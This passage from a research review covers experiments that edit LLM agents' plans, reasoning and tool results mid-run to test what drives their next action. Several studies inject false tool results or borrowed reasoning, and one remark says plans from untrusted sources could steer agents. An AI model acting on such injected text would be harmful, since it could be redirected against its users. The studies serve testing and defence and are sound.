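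These results suggest that local corrections can make many failed runs succeed, but they don't establish that each corrected step caused the failure. The comparison methods were a single pass and two kinds of self-correction, none of which reran the original step unchanged. Accepting any success among three tries also makes a chance success more likely. For example, if an unedited rerun succeeded 10% of the time, at least one of three independent reruns would succeed about 27% of the time.

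The corrections could also bring in new information, because the repair prompt included the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing that answer lowered scores by 21 percentage points on the web-search benchmark and 6 points on medical browsing. On both benchmarks, CausalFlow had a model predict how the changed run would end instead of rerunning the later steps. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether it reran those steps or predicted the outcome for mathematics.

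Luan and colleagues came closer to a controlled test of repairs. When they restarted failed runs from a randomly chosen step, 3.73% succeeded. When they restarted from a step that showed signs of trouble and added guidance about the problem, 20.15% succeeded. Every run received one attempt, so extra tries can't explain the difference. But they changed both the choice of step and the guidance, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

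### Live, recorded and simulated results

With live continuation, the agent's tools operate on the real environment or a restored copy after the fork. The agent receives the actual consequences of its new action, which the experimenter needs in order to measure the total effect of an edit. But real services also change for unrelated reasons. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia's server answered a request in the original run but returned a "too many requests" error in the later one.

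Replaying recorded observations avoids that variation. SymTrace, built by Luan and colleagues, restarts an agent and replays the recorded model replies and tool results up to a chosen point. It checks every request against the recording and stops if one doesn't match. After the chosen point, everything runs live.

They used this method to try to reproduce 536 failures. The same failure recurred in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% when they restarted the whole task. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the replay covered two or three steps, and about 26 points when it covered nine or more. Replaying the history therefore helps, but the agent can still continue differently from the same history.

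Replaying a recording restores the messages the agent read but not the changes its tools made. For example, replaying a message that confirms a new calendar event does not create the event, so a live branch that later tries to change it will fail. The experimenter has to repeat the write safely in the restored environment or use a checkpoint that already includes the event.

Replaying recorded tool results after the fork can create the mismatch between plan and history described earlier. If the edited branch requests prices and receives the recorded ratings, the agent may treat them as a tool error and try again. *The Replay Gap* similarly objects that static tests of model switching score "the wrong world".

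Experimenters can better measure the fixed-observation effect on one call by forking the run after the observation and changing the plan before the agent's next choice. Both branches then contain the real result of a call the agent made. This doesn't solve the problem for a long sequence of later calls, since the agent may soon make different calls in each branch.

Simulated tools offer a compromise. For example, a program with a small, fixed hotel database can return the ratings or prices the agent requests, and it will always give the same answer to the same request. Each branch therefore gets the correct result for its own action, unaffected by changes to a live website. But the simulation covers only the tools and situations its designers included.

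In software documentation, "replay" can mean what this report calls live continuation. For example, *Safe to Resume?* explains that replaying from a checkpoint in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, keeps the earlier state but executes the later model and tool calls again.

### How much identical runs differ

Simulated tools also let researchers measure the model's own variation. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 office-style tasks, using tools that always returned the same result for the same call. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between tool sequences averaged 0.87, while agreement between arguments averaged 0.69.

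Counting every difference in a call will therefore produce more noise than comparing only tool names. Many of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another, and argument agreement did not predict whether a run succeeded. It makes sense to decide beforehand which differences count. For the hotel task, a different list of hotels should count, but a different date format probably shouldn't.

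About 60% of the first differences in Yagubyan's study appeared in the first two steps. The tasks were short (even the hard ones averaged three calls), so this doesn't show that runs on longer tasks also tend to diverge that early. The timing also depends on the model. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions and found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per question. Runs of Llama 3.1 70B first diverged at the second step on about half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

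Runs still vary when the model's temperature is set to 0, which makes it choose the most likely next token (a word or word fragment). Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of software-repair agents and found differences at this setting too. Small numerical differences in how servers process requests can change a token.

In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B trying to fix a bug in the Django web framework began with the same 93 tokens. One run then continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. An experimenter who had edited the plan before one of these runs could easily have attributed the different result to the edit.

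*Davinci-Tool* (2026), a method for producing training data, tries to limit this kind of noise by sampling alternatives at the fork and then always choosing the most likely continuation. That should reduce later variation, but the results from Bjarnason and colleagues are still a reason to include unedited reruns. *The Replay Gap* measured how much action sequences differed after a fork, on a scale from 0 to 1. Control forks averaged between 0.09 and 0.72, depending on the setting, and forks with a different model averaged between 0.58 and 0.95. Changing the model produced more divergence than the matched control in every comparison, but a distance of 0.7 on its own could have come from either kind of fork.

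### How many forks an experiment needs

Li and colleagues measured repeat disagreement, the share of identical pairs that gave different outcomes, at between 0% and 18%. It was 13% for one of the two plan versions with gpt-5.4-mini on retail tasks. As an illustration, suppose that two unedited branches make different next calls in 13% of pairs, and that an edited and an unedited branch differ in 20%. The usual approximation for comparing two proportions gives the number of pairs needed in each condition:

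```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.13 × 0.87 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.13)²
  ≈ 437
```

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The experiment needs about 437 independent unedited pairs and 437 edited pairs. By comparison, Li and colleagues had 192 identical-input pairs for each plan version and model in their retail tasks.

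The number of pairs required depends heavily on the size of the effect. If edited pairs differed in 50% of cases, about 21 pairs per condition would be enough. If they differed in 16%, the experiment would need about 2,160. A small study can therefore detect an edit that redirects the agent about half the time, but it can't show that a subtle edit has no effect.

Comparing agents by their final results can require a lot of data. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, given the typical variation they observed, detecting a two-point improvement in success rate on a 500-task software benchmark takes about nine complete runs per agent, or about 4,500 task attempts each.

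The calculation for next calls assumes that every pair is independent, but ten forks from one run share a task and much of their history. If the agent misunderstood the user at the start, that mistake may affect all ten. Successive calls within a branch also depend on each other, since the model reads the earlier calls and results before making the next. Counting every fork and call as separate evidence would overstate the certainty of the result.

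A common correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs from each run and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If each run gives ten pairs and the correlation is 0.2 (an invented value), the multiplier is 2.8. The experiment would then need about 1,224 pairs per condition, from roughly 122 runs, instead of 437 pairs from 437 runs. More forks from the same run still help, but less than new runs do.

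Runs of the same task, or of tasks about the same customer, can be related too. Li and colleagues resampled whole customers to estimate the uncertainty in their retail and airline results, keeping each customer's tasks and repeats together. Luan and colleagues counted at most one outcome per original failure for each repair method, however many model and tool calls an attempt contained.

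## Does the next tool call follow the edited plan?

When a plan only decides which of two harmless lookups comes first, the agent usually follows it. The main evidence comes from *The Default Trap* by Li and colleagues, which also supplied the earlier hotel and flight examples. Switching which lookup the plan put first usually changed the agent's choice far more than deleting the whole plan did.

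### Two plans that differ in one priority

Li and colleagues looked for tasks in which the agent needs two pieces of information and can fetch either one first. In one retail task, a customer wants to change the address and items on one order and cancel another. Plan A prioritizes the order to be changed, and plan B prioritizes the order to be cancelled. The rest of the text is the same.

The study covered 96 retail tasks, 28 airline tasks and 36 AgentDojo tasks. Two OpenAI models, gpt-5.6-luna ("Luna") and gpt-5.4-mini ("Mini"), each ran every task twice with plan A, twice with plan B and once with no plan. Repeating this with a second wording of the plans brought the total to 3,200 short runs. The no-plan runs kept the instruction to continue helping the customer but left out the plan text.

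A run normally ended when the agent looked up one of the two targets. Preparatory calls, such as finding the customer's account, did not end it, so the choice under study could be the agent's second or third call. Each run had one of eight outcomes:

- **A** or **B**: the agent looked up that target first.
- **Both**: a single call covered the two targets.
- **Other**: the agent's choice matched neither target.
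- **Error**: the call failed. Mini twice gave hotel names to a tool for restaurant ratings.
- **Write**: the agent tried to change something, such as a bank customer's details, and the software stopped it.
- **Yield**: the agent replied without calling a tool.
- **Budget**: the agent used up its ten responses.

All eight outcomes count in the totals, so an agent that only asks the customer a question counts as not having chosen A.

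In the retail example, Luna followed both plans in every run and chose A without one, the same pattern as in the flight example.

### Switching the plan and removing it

Let P(A | plan) be the share of runs in which the agent looks up A first. Li and colleagues compare three differences:

```
D = P(A | plan A) − P(A | plan B)      the priority-switching effect
R = P(A | plan A) − P(A | no plan)     the plan-removal effect
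G = P(A | no plan) − P(A | plan B)

D = R + G
```

G is how much plan B moves the agent away from A, compared with having no plan. Adding R and G cancels the no-plan term, so the last line holds for any data, however the agent works.

On the retail tasks, Luna looked up A first in 90.89% of runs with plan A, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% with plan B (one run out of 384). In percentage points:

```
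D = 90.89 −  0.26 = 90.63
R = 90.89 − 84.90 =  5.99
G = 84.90 −  0.26 = 84.64
```

Switching the plan had an effect of about 91 points, while deleting it had an effect of about 6. The deletion effect is small because Luna usually looked up A even without the plan. If Luna had followed plan A in every run, R would still have been only 100 − 84.90 = 15.1 points. R would be zero for an agent that ignored its plan completely, so the deletion test separates agents that always follow their plans from those that ignore them by only 15 points, compared with 100 for the switching test.

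Removing plan B makes the plan look much more important. Luna looked up B first in 94.01% of runs with plan B and 2.60% of runs with no plan, a difference of 91.41 points. Luna followed the two plans about equally often, yet someone who ran only one of the deletion tests would conclude either that the plan hardly matters or that it matters a great deal, depending on which plan they removed.

| Tasks and model | A first, plan A (%) | A first, no plan (%) | A first, plan B (%) | Switching effect D (points) | Effect of removing plan A (points) | Effect of removing plan B (points) |
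|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Luna | 90.9 | 84.9 | 0.3 | 90.6 | 6.0 | 91.4 |
| Retail, Mini | 81.3 | 75.5 | 4.4 | 76.8 | 5.7 | 76.3 |
| Airline, Luna | 99.1 | 89.3 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 9.8 | 100.0 |
| Airline, Mini | 95.5 | 71.4 | 2.7 | 92.9 | 24.1 | 92.0 |
| AgentDojo, Luna | 85.4 | 66.7 | 18.1 | 67.4 | 18.8 | 48.6 |
| AgentDojo, Mini | 87.5 | 66.7 | 18.8 | 68.8 | 20.8 | 57.6 |

Across the six groups, D ranges from 67.4 to 99.1 points, while removing plan A has an effect of 5.7 to 24.1 points. D exceeded that effect by at least 40 points in every group under each of the several weightings of related tasks that Li and colleagues tried. Repeat disagreement was at most 18%, far too low to produce switching effects of this size.

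The priority had no effect on some tasks, which the averages don't show. With plan B, the AgentDojo agents still looked up A first in nearly a fifth of runs. In the hotel task, Luna requested prices even when the plan put ratings first.

The removal effect is still useful to someone deciding whether to write a plan, who needs to know what the agent would do without one. If Luna already starts with the right order, plan A adds little to the choice of where to start. But a small R is not evidence that the agent would also disregard a different plan. The same caution applies to coding agents, since Liu and colleagues found that agents with no plan still went through phases of the standard plan.

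### Reversing a list changes the default

The agent's behavior without a plan can also depend on details unrelated to the plan. Li and colleagues showed this on 40 retail and airline tasks, adding a third model, gemini-3.8-flash ("Gemini"). They replayed the account lookup before giving the agent its plan and, in half the runs, reversed the returned list of orders or reservations. The records were the same, and an agent that fetched the account again got the same reversed list. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 2,160 runs.

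When the agents had no plan, reversing the list changed how often they chose A by 63.3 to 98.3 points, depending on the model and the type of task. The switching effect, D, was the same in both orders, at 100 points for five of the six groups and 96.7 for Mini on airline tasks.

Luna's retail runs show how much this can change the result of a deletion test. Since D was 100 in both orders, Luna must have chosen A every time with plan A and never with plan B. Reversing the list lowered the no-plan rate by 96.7 points, so that rate was at least 96.7% with the original list and at most 3.3% with the reversed one. Removing plan A therefore lowered the rate by at most 3.3 points with the original list and at least 96.7 points with the reversed one, although the plan, the model and the customers' records were the same.

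A preference for items at one end of the list would explain the shift, and earlier work found something similar when models choose between tools. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models five interchangeable tools and rotated the list so that each tool came first once per query. Depending on the model, 17% to 50% of the choices would have had to move to another position to be spread evenly. Those models are older than the ones Li and colleagues tested, but they came from several developers, so sensitivity to list order is probably common.

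Randomising the list order doesn't fix the problem. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) point out that an agent with a tendency to take the first option can look indifferent when the experimenter alternates the order, because it chooses each option about half the time. If an agent always followed its plan and, without one, always took the first of two records, removing the plan would appear to make it choose the planned record 50 percentage points less often, averaged over both orders. The effect would actually be 0 points when the planned record was listed first and 100 when it was listed second.

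Deleting the plan also made the agents more likely to reply without looking anything up. In the list experiment, 88 of the 720 runs with no plan (about 12%) ended with a reply and no tool call, compared with 9 of the runs with a plan (less than 1%). Runs with no plan are therefore a poor baseline, because deleting the plan changes the agents' behavior in other ways. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the no-plan choices and the list order together with the removal effect for both plans.

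### A single sentence in place of the plan

The two plans differed in one sentence, so the rest of the plan may have had no effect. Li and colleagues tested this in another 3,240 runs, on 60 tasks with the same three models. Agents received the full plan, only the sentence stating the priority, the neutral text described earlier, or no plan.

In the retail and airline tasks, the sentence alone produced switching effects of 86.7 to 100 points, compared with 80.0 to 100 for the full plans. The 95% intervals for all six differences included zero, but some were wide. For Luna on airline tasks, the interval for the full plan's advantage ran from 0 to 23.3 points, so the full plan may help in some cases. It may also weaken the effect in others. Measured by how often the agent chose B, Mini's switching effect on retail tasks was 10 points lower with the full plan than with the sentence alone (interval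 1.7 to 20).

The neutral text had a clear effect in only one of the six retail and airline groups, Mini on airline tasks, where the model chose A 26.7 points more often. In the other five groups, the change in A was between −6.7 and +10 points, and every interval included or touched zero.

These results narrow the main finding. A large D shows that an agent responds to an instruction about what to look up first. It gives no evidence that the agent uses a sequence of steps, since an agent that read only the first sentence of its plan could produce the same result.

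Agents do much worse when a test requires them to carry out every step. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write a plan, then gave it to an ordinary ReAct agent running on the same model. They counted a run as following the plan if the agent carried out all the scorable steps in order, even with other actions in between. Only 12% to 45% of runs followed the plan on three benchmarks covering household tasks, websites and software repair. On a fourth benchmark, of web tasks, 42% to 68% did. Agents followed longer plans less often. With DeepSeek-V4 on the Mind2Web benchmark, the share fell from 73% for the shortest plans to 6% for plans of more than ten steps.

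Both sets of results can be true of the same agent. If an agent followed each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete a six-step plan in order in about 53% of runs. The studies also measure different things. Oota and colleagues did not edit the plans, so their figures show how well agents complied with the plans but not how much of that compliance the plans caused.

### Whole tasks

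Li and colleagues also let the agents finish 40 tasks, with up to 60 model responses in each run. In the retail and airline tasks, Mini played the customer and could see only the conversation. Three models, three conditions and three repeats per task gave 1,080 complete runs. The table shows the switching effect on the first relevant lookup alongside the share of runs that succeeded.

| Tasks and model | Switching effect D (points) | Success, no plan (%) | Success, plan A (%) | Success, plan B (%) |
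|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Luna | 93.3 | 80.0 | 77.8 | 75.6 |
| Retail, Mini | 82.2 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 68.9 |
| Retail, Gemini | 97.8 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 80.0 |
| Airline, Luna | 94.9 | 61.5 | 66.7 | 59.0 |
| Airline, Mini | 94.9 | 61.5 | 59.0 | 64.1 |
| Airline, Gemini | 100.0 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 33.3 |
| AgentDojo, Luna | 91.7 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| AgentDojo, Mini | 83.3 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| AgentDojo, Gemini | 33.3 | 100.0 | 86.1 | 80.6 |

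Having a plan changed the success rate by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points compared with having none. Both extremes come from AgentDojo, where each condition had only 36 runs per model, so the largest drop was seven runs and the largest gain was three. In the retail and airline tasks, the changes ranged from −6.7 to +5.1 percentage points, and all 12 intervals included or touched zero.

This is weak evidence that the plans made no difference to success. On retail tasks, for instance, Mini succeeded 6.7 points less often with plan B than with plan A, and the interval ran from a loss of 22.2 points to a gain of 6.7. The study therefore can't rule out a loss of 20 points, which would matter a great deal to a shop. There is good reason to expect little difference, though, because the agent needs both lookups to finish the task and so will usually end up with the same information under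 either plan.

On airline tasks, having a plan increased Gemini's average token use by about half, from 90,700 without a plan to 133,800 with plan A and 138,500 with plan B. The plan determined the first relevant lookup every time, but the success rate was about 31% both without a plan and with plan A, and 33% with plan B. The plans did not clearly make the agent faster either. After twenty responses, 30.8% of the runs without a plan had succeeded, compared with 25.6% with plan A and 28.2% with plan B.

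Gemini on AgentDojo is the clearest exception to the general result. Its switching effect was only 33.3 points, because its first choice often matched neither target. It also succeeded most often with no plan, even though it made fewer tool calls with one (5.8 and 5.6 on average, against 6.3).

### How far the result extends

The tasks were unusually suited to this test. Li and colleagues could use only 36 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks they considered, including 4 of the 40 office tasks. They excluded tasks where one lookup depended on the other and tasks where a single lookup supplied everything the agent needed. When the order of the steps matters, an agent may have good reason to depart from an edited plan, and D would probably be lower.

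A switching effect near 100 is also a poor measure of how strongly the plan influences the agent. Buecheler and colleagues studied the same problem in shopping agents by adding a sales message to one of two matched products, then raising that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. Six messages each led the agent to choose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Li and colleagues, in effect, tested plans only when neither lookup was slower or more expensive than the other. An experimenter could make the lookup favoured by the plan slower or more expensive and see when the agent stops choosing it.

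The timing was also favourable to the edited plan. The plan was new when the agent made its choice, and it remained visible for the rest of the run. In all 124 retail and airline tasks of the first experiment, the agent had made no earlier tool calls. A true mid-run edit would have to overcome the influence of whatever the agent had already done and written.

The plan also came in a developer message, so Luna and Mini may have followed it because it was an instruction from the developer. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of priority that OpenAI trains its models to follow when instructions conflict: system messages first, then developer messages, then the user, then tool results. An agent might respond differently to a plan that it wrote itself.

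The most similar test suggests that an instruction's channel and position both affect whether a model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, for example about which tool to call first, and moved the same text between messages. They counted only replies that followed one of the competing instructions. In these replies, the Qwen models followed an instruction at the start of the system message over later ones 6% to 42% of the time. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank developer messages above user messages, did so 63% and 76% of the time. When the developer message came last, the gpt-oss models followed its instruction about 88% of the time, compared with 54% to 63% for the same text in a user message.

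The plans in *The Default Trap* had the advantages of that last arrangement. They were in a developer message after the saved conversation, and no other instruction asked for a different order. But in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, Laddha and colleagues found that an instruction at the start of the system or developer message did worse than the same words in a labelled user message, by 6 to 49 points, for every model. These models' formats also place the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of sharing a message with those descriptions.

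Labelling a source as trusted seems to matter less. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept a statement's wording and position fixed and changed only whether it was labelled trusted or untrusted. Changing the label changed the agent's action in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the correct action, and in 1.7% when the statement supported it. A plan from an untrusted source might therefore steer an agent nearly as well as one from a trusted source, which would be a security problem. Testing this would require putting the same pair of plans in a developer message, a user message and the agent's own notes.

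No one seems to have published a repeat of the paired-plan test on newer models. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) uses GPT-6 Luna, a later model than the Luna that Li and colleagues tested, to review another agent's tool calls. Each call has a 50% chance of being reviewed before it runs. This is a controlled intervention, but it changes the calls directly and does not edit the plan.

Finally, most of the short runs ended before the agent saw anything that could contradict the plan, so the plan was easy to follow. In an example from *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), the experimenters edited an agent's written reasoning to list a file as unlocked, but the agent still acted on its earlier, unedited conclusion that it should leave the file alone. A paired-plan test that stops at the first lookup can't show whether an agent would stick to its plan in the same way after a tool result proved the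 plan wrong.

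## Which does the agent follow when its plan and the environment disagree?

When an agent's plan and its latest observation support the same action, an experimenter can't tell from the action which of them the agent followed. Suppose the next step of the hotel plan is "get the address of Hotel North", and the agent has just learned that Hotel North is the only hotel within the user's limit. An agent that follows its plan requests Hotel North's address, and so does an agent that has lost track of the plan and reads only the prices. To tell these agents apart, the experimenter needs a case where the plan names one hotel but the prices make another the better choice.

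### Crossing a plan edit with an observation edit

An experimenter can create cases where the plan and the environment agree or disagree by forking the run just after the price lookup and editing the plan, the observation, both or neither. Suppose the original plan names Hotel North, which costs 180, while Hotel South costs 240 and the limit is 210. The plan edit changes "North" to "South", and the observation edit swaps the two prices.

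| | North is affordable | South is affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Plan names North | Both favour North | Conflict |
| Plan names South | Conflict | Both favour South |

An agent that follows its plan requests the hotel named in the row label, whatever the prices, while one that follows the evidence requests the hotel named in the column heading. The difference between the two rows within a column is the effect of the plan with the observation held fixed, and the difference between the two columns within a row is the effect of the observation with the plan held fixed.

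Both conflict cells are necessary because an agent may have a default choice. An agent that always picks the first hotel on the list, Hotel North, would seem to follow its plan in the top-right cell and the prices in the bottom-left cell. The cells without a conflict serve as a check. If the agent often fails to request the right address in those cells, its choices in the conflict cells are weak evidence of whether it follows its plan or the prices.

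The agent may also follow neither and, for example, look up the prices again or ask the user. These responses need their own category because they suggest that the agent noticed the disagreement. Whether the agent should follow its plan depends on why the two disagree. It should drop a planned hotel that turns out to be too expensive, but keep to the plan if the price came from a web page that someone had tampered with.

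No published agent study seems to have run this design in full. Li and colleagues edited only the plan, while *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) edited only the evidence, comparing accurate tool results with misleading ones and with none. Withholding the result shows what the agent does from its own knowledge, which gives a baseline similar to the no-plan default. *Alpha* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, corrupted the planner's output in some trials and introduced physical or perceptual faults in others, but it doesn't appear to have crossed the corrupted output with false observations. Its language-model agent failed all 15 trials with corrupted planner output.

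### The file-lock task

The closest match is *Computation, Not Memory*, which independently varies an agent's history and the reasoning it reads just before acting. The agent manages three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It has up to eight turns to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one, and it must leave the report locked. The first observation lists all the locks. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job reverses the lock on one file. The next observation names that file but not its new state, so the agent must work out the current locks from the whole history.

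Qwen3-8B was much less likely to target locked files when it reasoned before each command. Of its attempts to move or delete a file, 22.8% targeted a locked one when it wrote commands directly, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned first.

To set up a conflict, the experimenters made two copies of a saved history and changed only the first observation, which listed one log file as locked in one copy and unlocked in the other. Nothing later in the history mentioned that file's lock. The model wrote separate reasoning for each copy. The experimenters then paired each history with each piece of reasoning and had the model write only the next command.

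| Reasoning written for | Actual history | Qwen3-8B moved the file (of 114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B moved the file (of 104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked file | Locked | 0 | 0 |
| Locked file | Unlocked | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| Unlocked file | Locked | 43 | 41 |
| Unlocked file | Unlocked | 45 | 41 |

With the borrowed reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, nearly as many as the 45 in which it moved the file when the history and the reasoning both made the move correct. The count was only 45 in that case because the agent often had something else to do first. When the reasoning was held fixed, changing the history affected this decision in at most two pairs.

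The history still had some influence. For Qwen3-8B, changing the history from locked to unlocked raised the average log probability of the move by 7.5 when the reasoning was for a locked file and by 1.5 when it was for an unlocked one. Making the same change to the reasoning raised it by 15.7 under the locked history and by 9.7 under the unlocked one. The history's smaller effect doesn't show up when counting commands because the history rarely changed which command was most likely.

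*The belief-action gap in language model agents* found a similar pattern with gpt-oss-20b in its grid world. The researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, using 396 pairs of decisions that had led to different moves. On average, the model gave the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where they cut the reasoning off, and the move from the decision that supplied the prompt 0.13 to 0.17.

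In both experiments, the model had to act immediately after the borrowed text, with no chance to write that something didn't fit. The grid-world study also suggests that a model is harder to redirect once it strongly favours an action. When the researchers added one sentence asserting that the runner-up move was correct, the model switched every time if its eventual choice had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

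Training can also make agents less likely to follow supplied reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gave models a plausible but wrong argument for one of two actions in 400 household-game decisions. The original model took the recommended action 81.75% of the time, but after being trained to evaluate actions, it did so 28.25% of the time. Results from two Qwen models may therefore not carry over to others.

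### Changing the facts but not the conclusion

The reasoning swap replaces everything at once, including the facts, inferences and chosen action. To find out which part matters, *Computation, Not Memory* kept the model's own reasoning and reversed only its explicit statements about whether the file was locked, for instance changing "beta.log is locked" to "beta.log is unlocked". As a control, the experimenters put the same words in capital letters.

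Reversing these statements changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair across both models and both versions of the history. But the reversal did make Qwen3-8B much less confident, when asked, that the file was locked. It also raised the log probability of moving the file by 4.2, about 28% of the rise that a full swap produced on the same pairs.

The agent apparently acts on the conclusion or intended step more than on the facts that led to it, as the earlier example of this edit illustrated. The evidence is fairly good but not conclusive, because the editing rule missed statements such as "alpha.log and gamma.log are locked" and sentences that called the file "it", so some of the original facts may have survived along with the conclusion.

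In a separate test, the experimenters gave the model no reasoning, only an accurate table of every file's lock and location immediately before the command. Without the table, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts were aimed at a locked file, and with it 32% were. For Qwen3.5-9B, the table lowered the share from 40% to 16%. When the models had their own reasoning, the shares were 6% and 4%. With the table, the models still often tried to move files it listed as locked, so having the right information did not ensure that they acted on it.

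For plan edits, this suggests changing the step and everything that depends on it. If an experimenter changes "Hotel North is the cheapest" to "Hotel South is the cheapest" but leaves "get the address of Hotel North" below it, a request for Hotel North's address doesn't show that the agent ignored its plan, because it may have followed the unedited instruction.

### An old note against a new event

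Another experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* complicates what the swap might suggest, that agents act on whatever text they are given even when the environment contradicts it. The experimenters chose points where the agent had correctly noted in an earlier reply that a file was unlocked. They continued each run in two branches, one where nothing happened to the file and one where the latest observation announced that its lock had been reversed, which made the note wrong. The table shows how often the agent then tried to move or delete the file, with its earlier notes still in the context.

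| Model | Reasons before acting | File still unlocked (of 75) | File newly locked (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 52 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 33 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 40 | 1 |

Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B acted almost as if the newly locked file were still unlocked. Its notes were partly the cause, because it tried to move the file in only 10 of the 75 cases when the experimenters removed the notes. The notes did not have this effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which tried to move the file 17 times with them and 20 times without.

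With fresh reasoning, both models responded much more to the event. Qwen3.5-9B almost stopped making the mistake, and in 36 of the 75 cases it checked the file's lock instead. Recording only "moved" or "did not move" would miss this check, which is probably the most sensible response to conflicting information.

Qwen3-8B still made 21 mistakes. In each case the file's lock had already been reversed at least once, and the model concluded that the file was unlocked, apparently because it failed to count the two events separately. When the experimenters repeated the test and labelled each event with the command it followed, mistakes fell from 26 to 13. Some mistakes that looked like the model following an old note were therefore failures to keep track of events.

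The experimenters also repeated the reasoning swap with files whose lock status had changed once since the opening list. Qwen3-8B again acted on the swapped-in reasoning, moving the currently locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it had its own reasoning. The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs with swapped-in reasoning and 7 with its own.

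This limits the main result, but it doesn't show that Qwen3.5-9B followed the history over the reasoning. A swap can only redirect an agent if the two texts lead to different actions. Even when the file was unlocked, the model's own reasoning led it to move the file in only 12 pairs, so the borrowed reasoning seldom contained a decision to move it. The swap exactly reversed the totals, from 7 and 12 moves to 12 and 7. When no lock had changed, the same model followed borrowed reasoning into moving a locked file in 155 of 303 pairs.

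### Why fresh reasoning differs from an earlier plan

An agent writes its plan before it has seen most of the observations, so a later event can make the plan wrong, as it did with the notes. The agent writes its reasoning for an action just before acting, when it has seen all the observations so far. That reasoning can misread the latest event, but it can't be out of date in the same way.

Fresh reasoning often ends by naming the next command, which leaves the model little to decide, whereas a plan step such as "choose an affordable hotel" leaves most of the decision open. An agent that reasons before every tool call considers the plan along with the request and its observations. Replacing the fresh reasoning skips that stage, but if only the plan is edited, the agent can still compare the new plan with its observations.

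In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), researchers gave a model a description of objects swapping places, then edited its internal activity so that it gave the wrong location for one of them. When they let the model reason before answering, it restated the starting positions and went through each swap again, which undid the edit. The experiment involved no plan, but an agent with a complete record of its tool results could correct a false plan step in the same way.

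The correction depends on the record being available. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting an agent's most recent reasoning lowered its score in one controlled test. In another, clearing the reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code left the final score unchanged. When the researchers hid a result the agent had already seen, the agent ran another step to recover it. An old plan probably matters most when it contains something that appears nowhere else, such as a decision the agent has not yet carried out.

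The file-lock results fit this account. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning before each command lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Also keeping earlier reasoning in the context lowered it by another 0.5 points in the eight-turn task, with an interval that included zero. The full history of events was always available in this task, so earlier reasoning may matter more to an agent that summarizes or deletes old observations. These results do not settle whether a plan's influence lasts over many steps.

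Agents can also fail to use new evidence when they reason afresh. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 decisions in which agents playing the household game ALFWorld reasoned about their next action without using what they had just observed. Measurements of the agents' beliefs showed that false beliefs formed after the previous action mostly persisted after the new observation. The study included only decisions with this failure, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

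A large effect in a reasoning swap is good evidence that a model acts on what it appears to have just concluded, but much weaker evidence that an agent would follow an edited plan when the environment contradicts it, particularly if the agent reasons between reading the plan and seeing the contradiction.

### Replacing a tool result instead of the plan

The reverse experiment gives the agent false evidence without changing its plan. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a 2026 conference paper, did this with ReAct agents answering questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions usually require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers took successful runs, replaced one tool result that the answer had depended on, and let the agent continue with accurate tools. They tested three models and six kinds of replacement in 3,175 runs.

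Of the runs the researchers judged, 87.5% still ended with the correct answer. gpt-4.1 recovered far more often (94% to 98% of the time) than Llama-3.3-70B (71% to 78%). Agents often noticed when a result was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually didn't notice when it was wrong and well written.

These results show that one false observation doesn't always determine the rest of a run, but they don't show that the agents followed a plan instead. An agent could find the right facts in a later search or already know the answer from its training. Starting from successful runs also favours questions the agent could answer. Only one result was altered and the tools were accurate afterwards, so most of the evidence the agent saw was true.

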